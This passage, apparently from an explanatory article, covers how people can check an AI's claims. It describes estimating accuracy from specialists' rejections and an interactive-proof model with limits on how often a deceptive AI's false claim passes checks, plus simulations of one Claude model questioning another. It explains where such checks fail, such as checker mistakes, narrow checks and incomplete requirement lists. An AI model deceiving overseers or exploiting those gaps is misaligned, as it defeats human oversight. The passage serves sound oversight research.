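But a "no" contains less information than a correct answer, so the overseer needs more "no" answers to estimate the AI's accuracy equally precisely. With four options and an AI that is right 70% of the time, she needs almost four times as many. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, she needs 71 times as many. On medical exam questions, the "no" answers alone gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. When the AI had to assign Japanese companies to 16 industries, the "no" answers gave an estimate of 10.8%, while correct answers gave 19.4%.

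Yin and colleagues ran these tests without specialists, generating the rejections from the answer keys, so every rejection was right. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If specialists wrongly rule out the AI's correct answer on 1% of the questions, the estimate falls by three percentage points when each question has four options and by 15 points when each has 16.

Someone also has to draw up the list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method for a software bug of unknown origin, by asking each component's engineer whether the bug could come from that component. If every engineer says no, the overseer learns that the list is incomplete or that someone is wrong. This is one of the few ways to discover that a concept is missing, but it works only because everyone can see that there is a bug. If the physiotherapy application had a fault outside all the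 specialists' fields, they would each report finding nothing wrong, just as they would if it were safe.

### Two ways for a check to fail

The person doing a check can make mistakes too. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many checks someone has to make before accepting an AI's claim, even if the AI is trying to deceive her. Their model assumes that she carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, and that a correctly done check passes a false claim with probability at most q.

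A check is certain to expose a false claim only if she carries it out correctly and it happens to reveal the fault. The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

1 − c × (1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which a check that she gets wrong always passes.

One of their examples is a check from 1977. An AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result, C. The person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, and then multiplies A by the result. She compares this with C multiplied by the same column. The two results always agree if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if a number in C is wrong. Switching the digit that multiplies the wrong number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of those digits. So q is 0.5, and she doesn't need to know where the error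 might be or how the AI did the calculation.

Suppose she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and the AI always gives her the details she asks for. Then a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and a true claim passes with probability at least 0.98. She uses a new random column for each check and rejects the claim as soon as one fails.

| Number of checks | False claim passes all (at most) | True claim passes all (at least) |
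|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |

If the overseer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, she should do exactly five checks. With four, too many false claims might get through, and with six, her own mistakes might make her reject too many true ones.

The rounds don't have to be independent, so the AI may adapt its answers to her earlier questions. But both limits must hold in every round, whatever happened in the rounds before. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate across people is not evidence that this condition holds. Suppose 98% of people do every check perfectly and 2% misunderstand the instructions and pass everything. The average success rate is still 98%, but a false claim passes five checks 5.1% of the time, above the formula's limit of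 3.5%. It passes ten checks 2.1% of the time, when the limit is 0.1%. More rounds can't bring the rate below 2%, because the people who misunderstood the instructions will pass the claim every time.

Checks are also weak if each covers only a small part of the claim. In another of their examples, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If she checks one requirement at random each time and is right 90% of the time, she needs 332 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list once would be much less work.

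The practice owner's list of requirements must also be complete. If it leaves out who can read the notes, an application without a row rule will pass every check on the list. For that fault q is 1, so the formula also gives 1, however many checks she does and however carefully she does them.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their method on people. They report simulations in which a weaker AI model questioned a stronger one as it saw fit, without prescribed checks like the one for tables. On GPQA, the test that outsiders with a search engine found hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and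 challenged only those it partly understood.
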